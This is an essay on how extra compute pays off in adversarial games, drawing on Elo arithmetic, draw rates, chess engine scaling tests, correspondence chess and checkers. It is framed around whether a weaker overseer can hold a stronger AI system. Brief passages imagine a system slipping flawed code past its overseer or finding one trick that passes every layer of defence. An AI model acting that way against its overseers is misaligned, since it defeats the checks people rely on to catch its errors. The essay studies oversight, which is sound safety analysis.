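# Diminishing returns to compute in adversarial games, and when a weaker overseer can hold a stronger system

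## Ratings, draws and what it means for a weaker player to hold

In AI safety, an overseer is a person or system that checks another system's work and can reject or stop what it does. The overseer is often the weaker of the two. Researchers call the use of weaker systems to supervise stronger ones scalable oversight. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a key proposal for controlling AI more capable than people. If the stronger system works against its overseer, does the overseer need comparable strength, or only enough to avoid losing?

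Games are a sensible place to look for an answer because people have measured playing strength for decades, and a program's strength depends on compute (the amount of calculation it uses), which experimenters can vary. Training compute is used to make the system before it plays, and test-time compute is used to choose each move. In some games extra compute soon stops changing the result, while in others it keeps helping until play is perfect.

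Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case, because any competent player can hold any opponent to a draw, however much compute the opponent has. The game has only 765 positions if rotations and reflections count as the same. A program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972 plays it perfectly, and so never loses, by following a short list of priorities. It completes a line if it can, otherwise blocks the opponent's line, otherwise makes or blocks a fork (a double threat), and failing that takes the centre, a corner or a side.

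A small board helps the defender, but a bigger one can be even easier to defend. On a five-by-five board where a player needs five in a row, the 24 squares around the centre can be divided into twelve pairs so that every row, column and long diagonal contains both squares of some pair. Whenever the opponent takes one square of a pair, the defender takes the other, so the opponent can never fill a line. If the opponent takes the centre, the defender can move anywhere, because an extra mark never hurts. Once someone has found the pairs, the defender can play without looking even one move ahead and still hold, which here means avoiding a loss to a stronger opponent, with or without a win.

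### Values and safe strategies

Both of these games are zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in any finite game of this sort with alternating moves, no chance and no hidden information, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This fixes the game's value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. A player plays perfectly by never making a move that worsens the result they can force. The value of tic-tac-toe is a draw, so the weaker player has a draw to hold. If the value were a win for the opponent, the weaker player would lose to perfect play no matter how well they played.

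Poker has hidden cards, so good players must randomise, and the value becomes an average. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, set out the standard definitions. Write u(s, t) for a player's average payoff when that player uses strategy s and the opponent uses t. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max over s of min over t of u(s, t) = min over t of max over s of u(s, t).

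The left side is the most a player can guarantee against every opponent, and the right side is the least to which an opponent can restrict that player. The two are equal, and this number is the value of the game, v. The exploitability of a strategy s is v minus its payoff against the worst possible opponent. A safe strategy has exploitability zero, so it guarantees at least v against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy and has unlimited compute.

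In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. It breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock and could easily be beaten. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to particular opponents in poker, describes the same tradeoff, in which equilibrium play protects against the worst case but may win less than it could against weak players. An overseer can probably accept winning less. It is more troubling that the protection holds only on average, because a safe poker strategy still loses many individual hands, and an overseer may not be able to tolerate a single loss.

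### The Elo scale

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings matter. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, and a player's average per game is the expected score. If "gap" is the difference between the two ratings, the weaker side's is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

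With a rating gap of 100, the weaker player expects 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)), or about 36% of the points. A gap of 400 gives 1/11, about 9%, and a gap of 800 gives 1/101, about 1%.

The Elo formula is equivalent to an older model, Bradley–Terry, in which each player has a positive strength and a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1/(1 + b/a). If each player's strength is 10^(rating/400), then b/a is 10^(gap/400), which gives the Elo formula. An Elo rating is therefore 400 times the base-10 logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. A player with ten times the strength of another is rated 400 points higher, and one with twice the strength about 120 points higher. Researchers convert freely between the two scales. For example, *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by contests between things they have built, computes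 Bradley–Terry strengths and reports them as Elo ratings with the mean set at 1000.

The shape of a progress graph depends on the rating scale. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten noted in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth. On the Bradley–Terry scale the same record is exponential growth, with strength rising by a third every year. Felten thought Elo was the more natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. A reader replied that only the ordering of the players is real and any number attached to it is arbitrary. That goes a little too far, because the chance of winning is real too, but both scales predict the same chances. It seems safer to judge progress by its effect on results than by the shape of a curve.

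The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table that Elo derived from a slightly different curve, and its figures differ a little from the formula's at large gaps. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, compared that table with 1.54 million rated games played between 2007 and 2010. The curve had the right shape, but favourites scored less than it predicted, as though each rating gap were five sixths of its stated size. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400, the weaker players took 11.8% of the points. At gaps of 700 to 900 they took between 0% and 2%. Part of the discrepancy may come from the rating rules, because FIDE then treated every gap above 400 as 400. As one reader of Sonas objected, this gave heavy favourites undeserved points. The error is small for present purposes, since a human chess player 800 points behind almost always loses.

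### What a rating gap leaves out

An expected score does not determine how often the weaker player holds. A score of 25% could mean winning a quarter of the games and losing the rest, or drawing half and losing half. If W and D are the chances of winning and drawing, the expected score is W + D/2 and the chance of holding is W + D. A weaker player with expected score s therefore has a chance of holding between s, if no games are drawn, and 2s, if the player never wins.

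| Rating gap | Strength ratio | Weaker side's expected score | Same, in FIDE's table | Chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% to 72% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 9% | 8% | 9% to 18% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 0% | 1% to 2% |

The Elo system counts draws but doesn't model how likely they are, a gap that *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) calls perplexing. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) fitted a model to correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and may use engines. The fitted chance of a draw is 42% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two players rated 2500.

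In this model a rating gap fixes the ratio of wins to losses but not the share of draws, so the effect of a 400-point gap depends on the players' level. A player rated 1100 holds against one rated 1500 about 25% of the time, while a player rated 2100 holds against one rated 2500 about 86% of the time. The stronger player wins ten games for every one lost in both pairings, but few games in the second are decisive. An ordinary Elo calculation from the second pair's results would give a gap of only about 40 points. A capability gap, meaning how much stronger one system is than another on some stated scale, is therefore a poor guide to how often the weaker side will hold unless one also knows how drawish the contest is.

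### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People who claim that compute has diminishing returns in a game can mean at least three different things.

Diminishing returns may mean fewer rating points per doubling of compute. Suppose one doubling adds 100 points, the next 70 and the one after that 50. The player is still improving, and a rival who stops adding compute still falls behind, but more slowly. Even a constant gain per doubling is a diminishing return on raw compute, since each equal gain takes twice as much compute as the last. At 120 points per doubling, Bradley–Terry strength rises in proportion to compute; at 60 points, it rises as the square root.

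Diminishing returns can also mean that the result stops changing. Widening a gap from 800 points to 1200 cuts the weaker side's expected score from 1% to 0.1%, a difference that would be hard to notice over a hundred games. Here the result has stopped changing because the weaker side already loses nearly every game, whereas in tic-tac-toe it has stopped changing because everybody draws, and that distinction matters a great deal to an overseer.

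The remaining possibility is that the players reach perfect play. Engels and colleagues call this task saturation, and illustrate it with two superintelligent tic-tac-toe players who always tie. Felten's post argues that perfect play also puts a ceiling on chess ratings. A player who errs on 1% of moves, in games of fifty moves a side, makes an average of one error every two games, so at least half the games contain none. If the player scores 50% in those error-free games against a perfect opponent, it scores at least 25% overall, which by the Elo formula puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection.

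Programs that play perfectly in this sense can still differ in how often they beat weaker opponents. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe preserves the draw, but a corner opening leaves the second player only one safe reply out of eight, the centre, while a centre opening leaves four. A program that uses this fact will beat more careless opponents than one that doesn't, but it will do no better against someone who knows the safe replies.

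### Why oversight can be lopsided

In chess, a draw is worth the same to both players, but an overseer often needs only a draw. If a system submits code with a hidden flaw and the overseer rejects it, the system gains nothing. The overseer can nearly always refuse. But an overseer that refuses everything, though it never loses, gets no useful work done, so a useful overseer must sometimes accept.

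However, the adversary may need only one success. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyber security, notes that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has not found and fixed, while the defender has to look for all of them. Repetition makes this worse. An overseer that holds in 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of holding through a hundred of them. At 99.9%, the chance is 90% for a hundred attempts but only 37% for a thousand. Chances multiply in the same way in nested oversight, a chain in which each checked system becomes the overseer of a somewhat stronger one, because every link has to succeed. If each of five links has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 59% chance.

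The imbalance can also favour the defender. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) points out that an intruder in a computer network has to avoid leaving any noticeable trace, while the defender needs to spot only one to start a response. Layers of defence help for a similar reason. If each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten, an extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. But the layers may not fail independently, since a capable adversary will look for a trick that passes all of them at once. Defenders can also change the rules. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) lists ways to slow an attacker down, including human approval before risky actions, limits on data transfers and account lock-outs.

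So a player's strength in its particular role is what matters. Engels and colleagues give each language model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as adversary, and the overseers' measured success differs widely between games. If the task favours the overseer, a generally weaker model can have a higher rating as overseer than its stronger opponent has as adversary. When both sides approach a performance ceiling, there may be little skill advantage left for either to use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that, near a ceiling, safety from AI misuse depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In game terms, it depends on the value of the game. The paper's example is a very capable protein predictor, which might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model.

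People disagree about how far strategic advantage can grow in contests outside board games. Some expect it to level off, partly because an unpredictable world limits how far ahead any planner can usefully see. Others expect it to keep growing well past human level, because the world offers far more possible moves than any board and people may be choosing among them badly.

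## Chess engines given more computing time

A chess program, or engine, has to search because nobody has a short list of safe moves for chess. It tries each of its moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. It then plays the move that guarantees the highest score whatever the opponent does. Programmers call this minimax search. Stockfish, the free engine that dominates computer tournaments, searches one ply deep (a ply is a move by one side), then two, then three, until time runs out, according to its developers' FAQ. A complete search to a depth of nine plies finds every forced mate in five.

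Complete search soon requires too much computation. With 30 legal moves in a typical position, each extra ply multiplies the work by 30, so even an engine that evaluates millions of positions a second would only reach a depth of eight or ten. Engines go deeper by discarding moves that look bad, searching doubtful moves less deeply, and following forcing moves such as checks further. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 searches on average only about 1.5 moves per ply. Because it skips so many moves, it sometimes misses a short mate that a complete search would have found.

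Stockfish's *Useful data* reports the project's own test results. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 examines about 3,600 positions to reach depth 10, 631,000 to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30. Because each extra ply multiplies the number of positions examined, depth grows roughly with the logarithm of time, and testers usually ask how many rating points each doubling of time adds. Each extra ply also adds less playing strength at greater depths. A depth-8 search beat a depth-7 search by 191 rating points, but depth 18 beat depth 17 by only 52.

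### Ladders from Belle to Stockfish

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson tested how search depth affected the strength of his chess machine Belle by playing copies that searched to different depths against each other, twenty games per pairing. The depth-3 copy scored 4 out of 20 against the depth-4 copy, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the depth-5 copy. These scores correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points. By a rule of thumb from the period, each doubling of speed was worth 100 rating points. An extra ply of depth required about 5.5 times as much computation, or nearly two and a half doublings, so it should have added about 250 points. In a larger experiment, with depths from 4 to 9, Thompson found that the gains fell off above a rating of about 2000. Twenty games per pairing were too few to show how fast they fell, and deeper searches took too long to test.

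Around 2013, Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, ran a much longer series of matches between copies of the engine Houdini 3. In each match, one copy could examine twice as many positions per move as the other. The first doubling, from 2,000 positions to 4,000, gained 303 points over 5,000 games. Every later doubling gained less, and the eleventh gained 79 points. Laskos then added two more doublings, which gained 78 and 68 points. The last match took three days to play.

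Stockfish 8 seemed to level off sooner than Houdini. In hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, the first increase in positions per move gained Stockfish 335 points, and the last four gained 35, 28, 20 and 14. The last increase, from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions, covered a range close to that of Houdini's last step but gained only a fifth as many points.

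However, the 14-point gain comes from only 100 games and corresponds to a score of 52%. hippke did not report the number of draws, so this estimate assumes 70. When the average score is near 50%, a draw adds almost no variance and a win or loss adds about 0.25 (half a point squared). The variance per game is therefore about 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the standard deviation is about 0.27. Over 100 games, the standard error of the average is a tenth of that, or 2.7 percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error is about 19 rating points. The 95% range for the gain runs from about −23 to +51, which includes no gain at all. Narrowing that range to five rating points either side of the estimate would take about 5,600 games.

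The figure of 14 deserves little weight by itself, and the top four steps together are better evidence. They average 24 points, and if each step had 100 games, the margin of error on that average is roughly 19 points either way, about half the margin for a single step. Stockfish 8 therefore probably gained less from a doubling than Houdini 3 did. The two engines may also do different amounts of work per position, so neither engine's results give a general rule for chess.

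The gains have fallen further since. In fast games from March 2026, Stockfish 18 gained 12 points from going from one processor core to two, and another 10 from two to four. The rival engine Reckless gained 12 and 14. The matches ran to thousands of games, with a margin of error of two or three points on each rating, and about nine games in ten were draws. Doubling the cores helps slightly less than doubling the time, because the cores duplicate some of each other's work. Even allowing for this, the 2026 gains are far below those in older tests by the Stockfish project, where eight threads gained 179 points over one thread in one-minute games and eight times the time gained 218, or about 73 per doubling.

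The same month, Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the gain for today's top engines at "almost 0". Another forum member replied that if doubling the time were worthless, one could also halve it repeatedly without loss. That is a fair objection to a gain of exactly zero, since gains of 10 or 12 points add up. Blass also imagined a game whose winner depends on whether some enormous number is odd or even. Engines without enough time to calculate the number would gain nothing from an extra hour, even though they would be far from perfect play. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a task is too hard for extra compute to help or that the players have almost mastered it.

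In chess it more likely means the latter. In a 2016 thread called *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated from the engine Komodo that at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, doubling the time would stop helping and all games between copies would end in draws. Rating lists differ too much for an exact check, but engines rated around 3800 on the scale of the 2026 tests draw about nine games in ten and still gain a little from more time.

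### What the draws hide

A rating gain mixes two things: how often either side wins at all, and how the wins divide. If W and L are the shares of games that the side with more time wins and loses, its score exceeds 50% by (W − L)/2. Let r be its number of wins per loss. As long as the score is not too far from even,

rating gain ≈ 347 × (share of decisive games) × (r − 1)/(r + 1).

In October 2021 the website of Rebel, a long-running chess program, published 35,750 games, most of them from time-odds matches, in which one side gets more time than the other. When Stockfish 14 played itself with two seconds a move against one, the side with more time scored 55.4%, and 84.1% of the games were draws. That side therefore won about 13.4% of the games and lost about 2.6%. The extra second added only 38 rating points, but the side that had it won about five of every six decisive games.

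The table applies the same arithmetic to other engines, and to three steps of Laskos's ladder.

| Engine and match | Rating gain | Draws | Wins with more time | Losses with more time | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, 4,000 v 2,000 positions | 303 | 16% | 77% | 7% | 11.0 |
| Houdini 3, 128,000 v 64,000 | 156 | 38% | 52% | 10% | 5.2 |
| Houdini 3, 16.4 million v 8.2 million | 68 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 3.9 |
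| Zevra 2.4 (about 2600), 2 s v 1 s | 101 | 48% | 41% | 12% | 3.5 |
| Fruit 2.1 (about 2700), 2 s v 1 s | 121 | 39% | 48% | 13% | 3.6 |
| Stockfish 11 (about 3500), 2 s v 1 s | 88 | 65% | 30% | 5% | 6.1 |
| Stockfish 14 (about 3700), 2 s v 1 s | 38 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 5.2 |

Zevra, the weakest engine in the tests, gained more than twice as many rating points as Stockfish 14 from the same doubling of computing time. But Zevra won 3.5 games for every loss, while Stockfish won 5.2. Zevra's rating gain was larger only because it drew a smaller share of its games.

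Houdini's results are more mixed. Extra time helps a great deal at first, when the engine can search only a few plies ahead, but its wins per loss fall from 11 to 5 over the first six steps. After that, the ratio falls slowly while draws become more common. If the last step had produced only as many draws as the first, its 3.9 wins per loss would have meant a gain of about 189 rating points instead of 68.

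With still more time for both sides, Stockfish 14 gained 35 points in Rebel's tests from two seconds to four, 15 from four to eight, and 24 from eight to sixteen. The corresponding wins per loss were about 4.2, 2.2 and 4.4. There may be a decline, but the last match had fewer than thirty decisive games, which is too few to show one.

Frequent draws make extra computing time less of an advantage, because a draw is a good result for a player trying only to avoid defeat. Stockfish 14 with one second avoided defeat in about 87% of its games against itself with two seconds, while Zevra did so in only 59%. The ratio of wins to losses measures which side makes the serious mistakes, while the share of decisive games measures how often either side makes a mistake serious enough to lose. Better play has eliminated most of those losing mistakes. Extra time mattered more to Stockfish 14 with four doublings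 instead of one, and the copy with sixteen seconds scored 66.8% against the copy with one.

The distinction also helps to explain a large disagreement about how much stronger engines can get. Laskos fitted a curve to Houdini's gains from each doubling, summed the gains over infinitely many doublings, and estimated that a perfect engine would be rated about 4810 on a list where Houdini 3 had 3170. Course notes from the University at Buffalo argue that no player can be rated more than 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3800s. Differences between rating lists are unlikely to explain a gap of about a thousand points. The lower estimate comes from applying reasoning like Felten's to an engine that could draw half its games against a perfect opponent.

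Adding up rating gains from many steps of self-play also tends to exaggerate the total improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) notes that Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in Stockfish's own tests, but by only 379 on a rating list that includes many other engines. The lower ceiling seems more plausible, although it depends on an assumption about how well today's engines would do against an opponent that isn't available to test.

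### Why testers start from unbalanced openings

Frequent draws make it harder for developers to measure improvements. In an example from the Stockfish project, an engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. This is a convincing victory, but it is worth only about 60 rating points. Small improvements are much harder to detect, and measuring them accurately typically takes tens of thousands of games.

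Testers now often start games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. These positions are close to the boundary between a draw and a loss, so a small mistake is more likely to change the result. The engines play each position twice, swapping sides, so neither benefits overall. Two equal engines might each win with the better side and tie the pair 1–1. A stronger engine can win the pair by winning with the better side and drawing with the worse one.

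The apparent return on compute depends heavily on the openings used. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 9 shrinks from 470 points in the fastest games to 338 in longer ones and 268 in the longest. Stockfish's own comparison of versions 14 and 17 used both balanced and unbalanced openings. From balanced positions, the newer version's lead fell from 108 points in ten-second games to 72 in one-minute games. From unbalanced positions, it barely changed, going from 165 points to 164. Stockfish 17 won 85% of the pairs of one-minute games from unbalanced positions and lost about 0.5%.

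The benefit of extra time also declines less when fewer games end in draws. In another set of tests by the Stockfish project, each version from 5 to 17.1 played itself with one side given 20% more time, and about half the games were drawn. The extra time gained Stockfish 5 31 points and Stockfish 17.1 29 points, and the fifteen versions in between gained from 28 to 39. Since 20% more time is about a quarter of a doubling, these gains amount to more than 100 points per doubling. In an earlier tournament of five-second games, the gain did fall, from about 38 points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15. That decline is still much smaller than the one in ordinary matches, where the gain fell from about 70 points per doubling to 12.

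Similar rating gains can reflect very different ratios of game pairs won to lost, which complicates comparisons between Stockfish releases. The Stockfish project reported that version 16 gained up to 50 rating points over version 15 and won up to twelve times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 19, the newest, reportedly gained up to 44 points over version 18, but won only a little more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

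A weaker player's chances of drawing depend as much on the opening as on thinking time. In a balanced position, the defender can make several small concessions and still draw, but if the defender's position is already close to lost, the stronger player can win with almost any extra skill or time.

### Buying back skill with time

If each doubling of computing time adds 70 rating points, a weaker engine needs 5.7 doublings, or about 52 times as much compute, to make up a 400-point deficit. At 35 points per doubling, it needs about 2,800 times as much. The compute required grows exponentially with the deficit, and faster once the returns have begun to fall.

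In the Stockfish project's tests, version 14, from 2021, needed about six times as much time as version 17, from 2024, to match it in ten-second games. In one-minute games it would need about sixteen times as much. That second figure is extrapolated, because the matches stopped at eight times, where the old version was still 46 points behind from unbalanced openings. The newer engine gains more from each additional second, so the multiple needed to catch up rises as the games get longer.

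hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, in games of thirty seconds or less. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, needed about 800 times as much, searching 16 million positions per move against Stockfish 13's 20,000. With equal time on a modern machine, Rebel 6 won none of its 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and drew 18 (less than 1%), all with the white pieces.

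The modern machine gave Rebel 6 about 200 times the compute it had on a 1994 home computer. By hippke's estimate, this added 274 rating points, or about 36 per doubling. The total gap between Rebel 6 on the old computer and Stockfish 13 on a new one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23% of the progress over 25 years. Over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and 13, it accounted for 30% to 50%. Hardware's share is smaller over longer periods because an old program gains less from each successive doubling.

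The reverse comparison runs a new program on an old computer. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) uses "hardware overhang" to mean that enough compute is available for some level of performance but the algorithms are not yet good enough to use it. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. hippke first estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, then moved the date to 1997 after measuring the engine's speed on old processors more directly. Home-computer programs of the time did not reach that level until around 2006, so the overhang lasted about ten years.

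A hundredfold time advantage does not always make up for using an older program. In May 2026, Kovaci, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave the engine Houdini 6 a time limit of 15 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, and gave twenty newer engines a hundredth of that. Houdini scored 49.9% over 600 games, level with the field as a whole. In its 30 games against Stockfish 17, the strongest of the newer engines, it won 2, drew 16 and lost 12. This is a small sample, but Houdini was clearly still the weaker side, and the extra time mostly helped it draw rather than win.

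More search may not be enough when an engine scores positions wrongly, because a deeper search can repeat the mistake in millions of positions. Houdini scores positions with handwritten rules, whereas newer engines use small neural networks trained on very large numbers of positions. In a game that Houdini lost to Hobbes, one of the newer engines, Hobbes attacked Houdini's king and by move 20 scored the position as 2.8 pawns in its own favour. Houdini searched for about a minute and a half before replying and still scored the position as almost level. Eight moves later, Hobbes scored its advantage at 8 pawns, while Houdini scored its own deficit at little more than one.

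## Drawn games: correspondence chess, engine matches and checkers

Most games between top chess engines end in draws, but both players in those games are very strong. A drawish game, meaning one that competent players usually draw, ought to help a player who only wants to avoid losing. It might help much weaker players too, or only those who already play almost perfectly. In correspondence chess, engine matches and checkers, the players who avoid losing are mostly close to perfect already.

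### Chess at five days a move

Correspondence players average about five days a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. A world championship final normally has 17 players who each play one another once, making 136 games. The table uses figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) for all but the latest final.

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
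|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

Wins through better play are even rarer than these figures suggest. All ten wins in the 33rd final were awarded because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other 126 games were draws, and the ten players credited with wins share the title. By August 2026, players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

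In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 games out of 16. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) noted that these games mostly stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions, as if the player had forfeited. The other 120 games produced four wins, one of which followed an apparent clerical error in entering a move. That leaves three ordinary wins in 120 games. (The Spectator Australia counted only one, but the full table of results has three.)

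Jon Edwards won the title on a tiebreak with two wins and fourteen draws. One win came from the clerical error and the other from the player who seems to have forfeited. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes using two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he spent thousands of hours, many of them in 12-hour days, on a single game against Sergey Osipov, who answered almost every move within a day.

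In that game, Edwards planned to make Osipov push one pawn to a square where it would leave Black's position open to attack. Getting the pawn halfway there took 37 moves. Edwards believed the next step was possible too, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after fifty such moves by each side. Edwards tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

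The lowest-rated finalist, Stefan Ulbig, was 158 points below the highest-rated one and lost to nobody. Correspondence ratings compare people who all have strong engines and know how to use them, so this result doesn't show that a weak player can hold at this level. Edwards dismissed the idea that a casual player running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with these experts as a fantasy, and challenged anyone who believed it to prove it. Edwards also pointed out that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from high-performance computing, finished near the bottom of the team Olympiad.

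The laptop may do better than Edwards allowed, because Edwards's examples of people outthinking engines are wins from games that began between 2014 and 2017, before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) acknowledges that the new engines changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring of the kind tried against Osipov may be the main hope people have left.

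Organisers are now looking for ways to separate players who don't beat each other. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) put the draw rate at about 98% in many tournaments and announced a trial tiebreak that splits the points 3–1 when a drawn game leaves one side with more material. Another trial event starts from unbalanced openings. Harvey Williamson, one of its players, welcomed the change in *ICCF tries to value draws* (jefk, Williamson and Laight, 2025).

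### How weak an engine can be and still hold

Engine matches give a better test, because testers can pair engines of different strengths. One participant in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess's forum, estimated that an engine must be more than 200 rating points below the top before it loses to Stockfish even occasionally from a balanced position, with three minutes a move on a modern eight-core processor.

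That margin would be smaller in ordinary chess. The estimate uses the rating list of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which starts its games from unbalanced positions, and such positions widen the gaps between engines. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl matched Stockfish 16 against a close rival, Torch 1, from many sets of openings. Stockfish led by 15 to 24 points from balanced openings and by around 80 from unbalanced ones. If the championship's list widens gaps by a similar factor, 200 points on it would be only 40 to 60 points in ordinary chess.

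Engines this close to the top do lose when they have less time. Torch lost 6% to 8% of its games from the balanced openings when it had about three minutes per game. In *Perfect book 2023 no longer perfect?*, a forum member played Stockfish 17.1 against three other leading engines at thirty seconds a game plus one second a move, from openings chosen for their balance. The published percentages work out to 88 wins for Stockfish, 512 draws and no losses. The opponents drew about 85% of the games, so they could usually hold Stockfish, but not reliably.

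An engine can also often hold an opponent that has much more time. In Rebel's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 with two seconds held about 76% of its games against a copy with sixteen seconds, and Dragon 2.5 held about 65% under the same conditions. However, the copy with less time has the same chess knowledge as its opponent and still searches far more positions than a person could.

Kominek, in *Chess is a draw* (2023), looked for the amount of search at which different versions of Stockfish stop losing from the normal starting position. The opponents were other copies and versions of Stockfish, each searching a fixed number of positions per move.

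| Version | Least search at which it had not lost |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 15.1 | 8 million positions per move |
| Stockfish 15 | 16 million |
| Stockfish 14 | 64 million |
| Stockfish 13 | 256 million |
| Stockfish 12 | 128 million |
| Stockfish 10 and 11 | none found, up to 537 million |

Kominek treated these figures as lower bounds that harder opponents could only raise. Stockfish 15.1 lost none of its 88 games at 8 million positions per move, though that record is compatible with losing one game in thirty. Stockfish 11 searched about 64 times as much, at 537 million positions per move, and lost 7 of its 16 games. The two versions faced different opponents, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier evidence that searching longer often fails to correct a bad evaluation.

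### Checkers and Marion Tinsley

Checkers is more drawish than chess. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, so they could not examine them all.

To prove that checkers is a draw, researchers used programs that worked backwards from finished games to calculate the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until they reached those positions. To prove that Black can at least draw, the search has to consider every White move, but needs only one good Black answer to each. If there are b moves at every turn, a full search of n turns covers about bⁿ lines, while a proof for one side needs only about the square root of that. A similar search showed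 that White can at least draw too. The work began in 1989 and took 18 years, with interruptions.

Anyone with the finished proof and the databases can now hold a draw against any opponent with little searching. The guarantee applies to games that follow the proof from the start, so it doesn't help a player who has already blundered into a lost position.

Schaeffer's program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, long before the proof was complete. Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games between 1950 and 1995. In their 1992 match, Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and 33 were draws. In a second match in 1994, they drew all six games before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. Across both matches, Tinsley avoided defeat in 43 of 45 games against an opponent that calculated far more than he did.

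In an earlier game, in 1990, Tinsley remarked after Chinook's tenth move that the program would regret it, and Chinook resigned 26 moves later. Tinsley had spent decades learning which positions were safe, and this knowledge made up for his slower calculation. The matches therefore show a player with far less compute holding a stronger calculator. But Tinsley may have been the most accurate person ever to play checkers, so they are poor evidence that an average club player could do the same.

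### The rating of perfect play

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten argued that perfect play puts a ceiling on ratings. His argument works only for an engine that sometimes draws against a perfect opponent. A player who always loses could be any distance below perfection, since the Elo formula gives no finite rating gap for a score of zero.

Felten reported an estimate by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess players' error rates, that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. Stockfish was then at about 3400, and Felten guessed 3500 for AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program. At those ratings, AlphaZero would have scored about 36% against a perfect player. Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.

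Some engine ratings have since passed 3900, but no engine can play better than perfectly. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so a list could add 300 points to every player without changing any prediction. Each list also has its own hardware, time limits and opponents, so a limit calculated for one doesn't apply to another.

Changes in the openings make comparison harder still. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman pointed out in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, an engine's rating will depend on how many of its games came from each group. In June 2023 the Stockfish project dropped balanced openings from its regular comparisons between versions, a change that a contributor to *Stockfish and Tactics* complained about.

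With unbalanced openings, engine ratings may be able to rise much further. A contributor to *Testing depend largely on good Openings* saw no obvious limit and suggested that ratings might reach 5000 or 6000. The reasoning starts from two engines that never lose when they have the better side. The stronger one can at best win with that side and draw with the other, scoring 1.5 points out of 2, or 75%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 191 points. But a third engine might beat the stronger one by the same margin, a fourth might beat the third, and so on. Perfect play would still set a limit, but nobody knows how many such steps are possible before reaching it.

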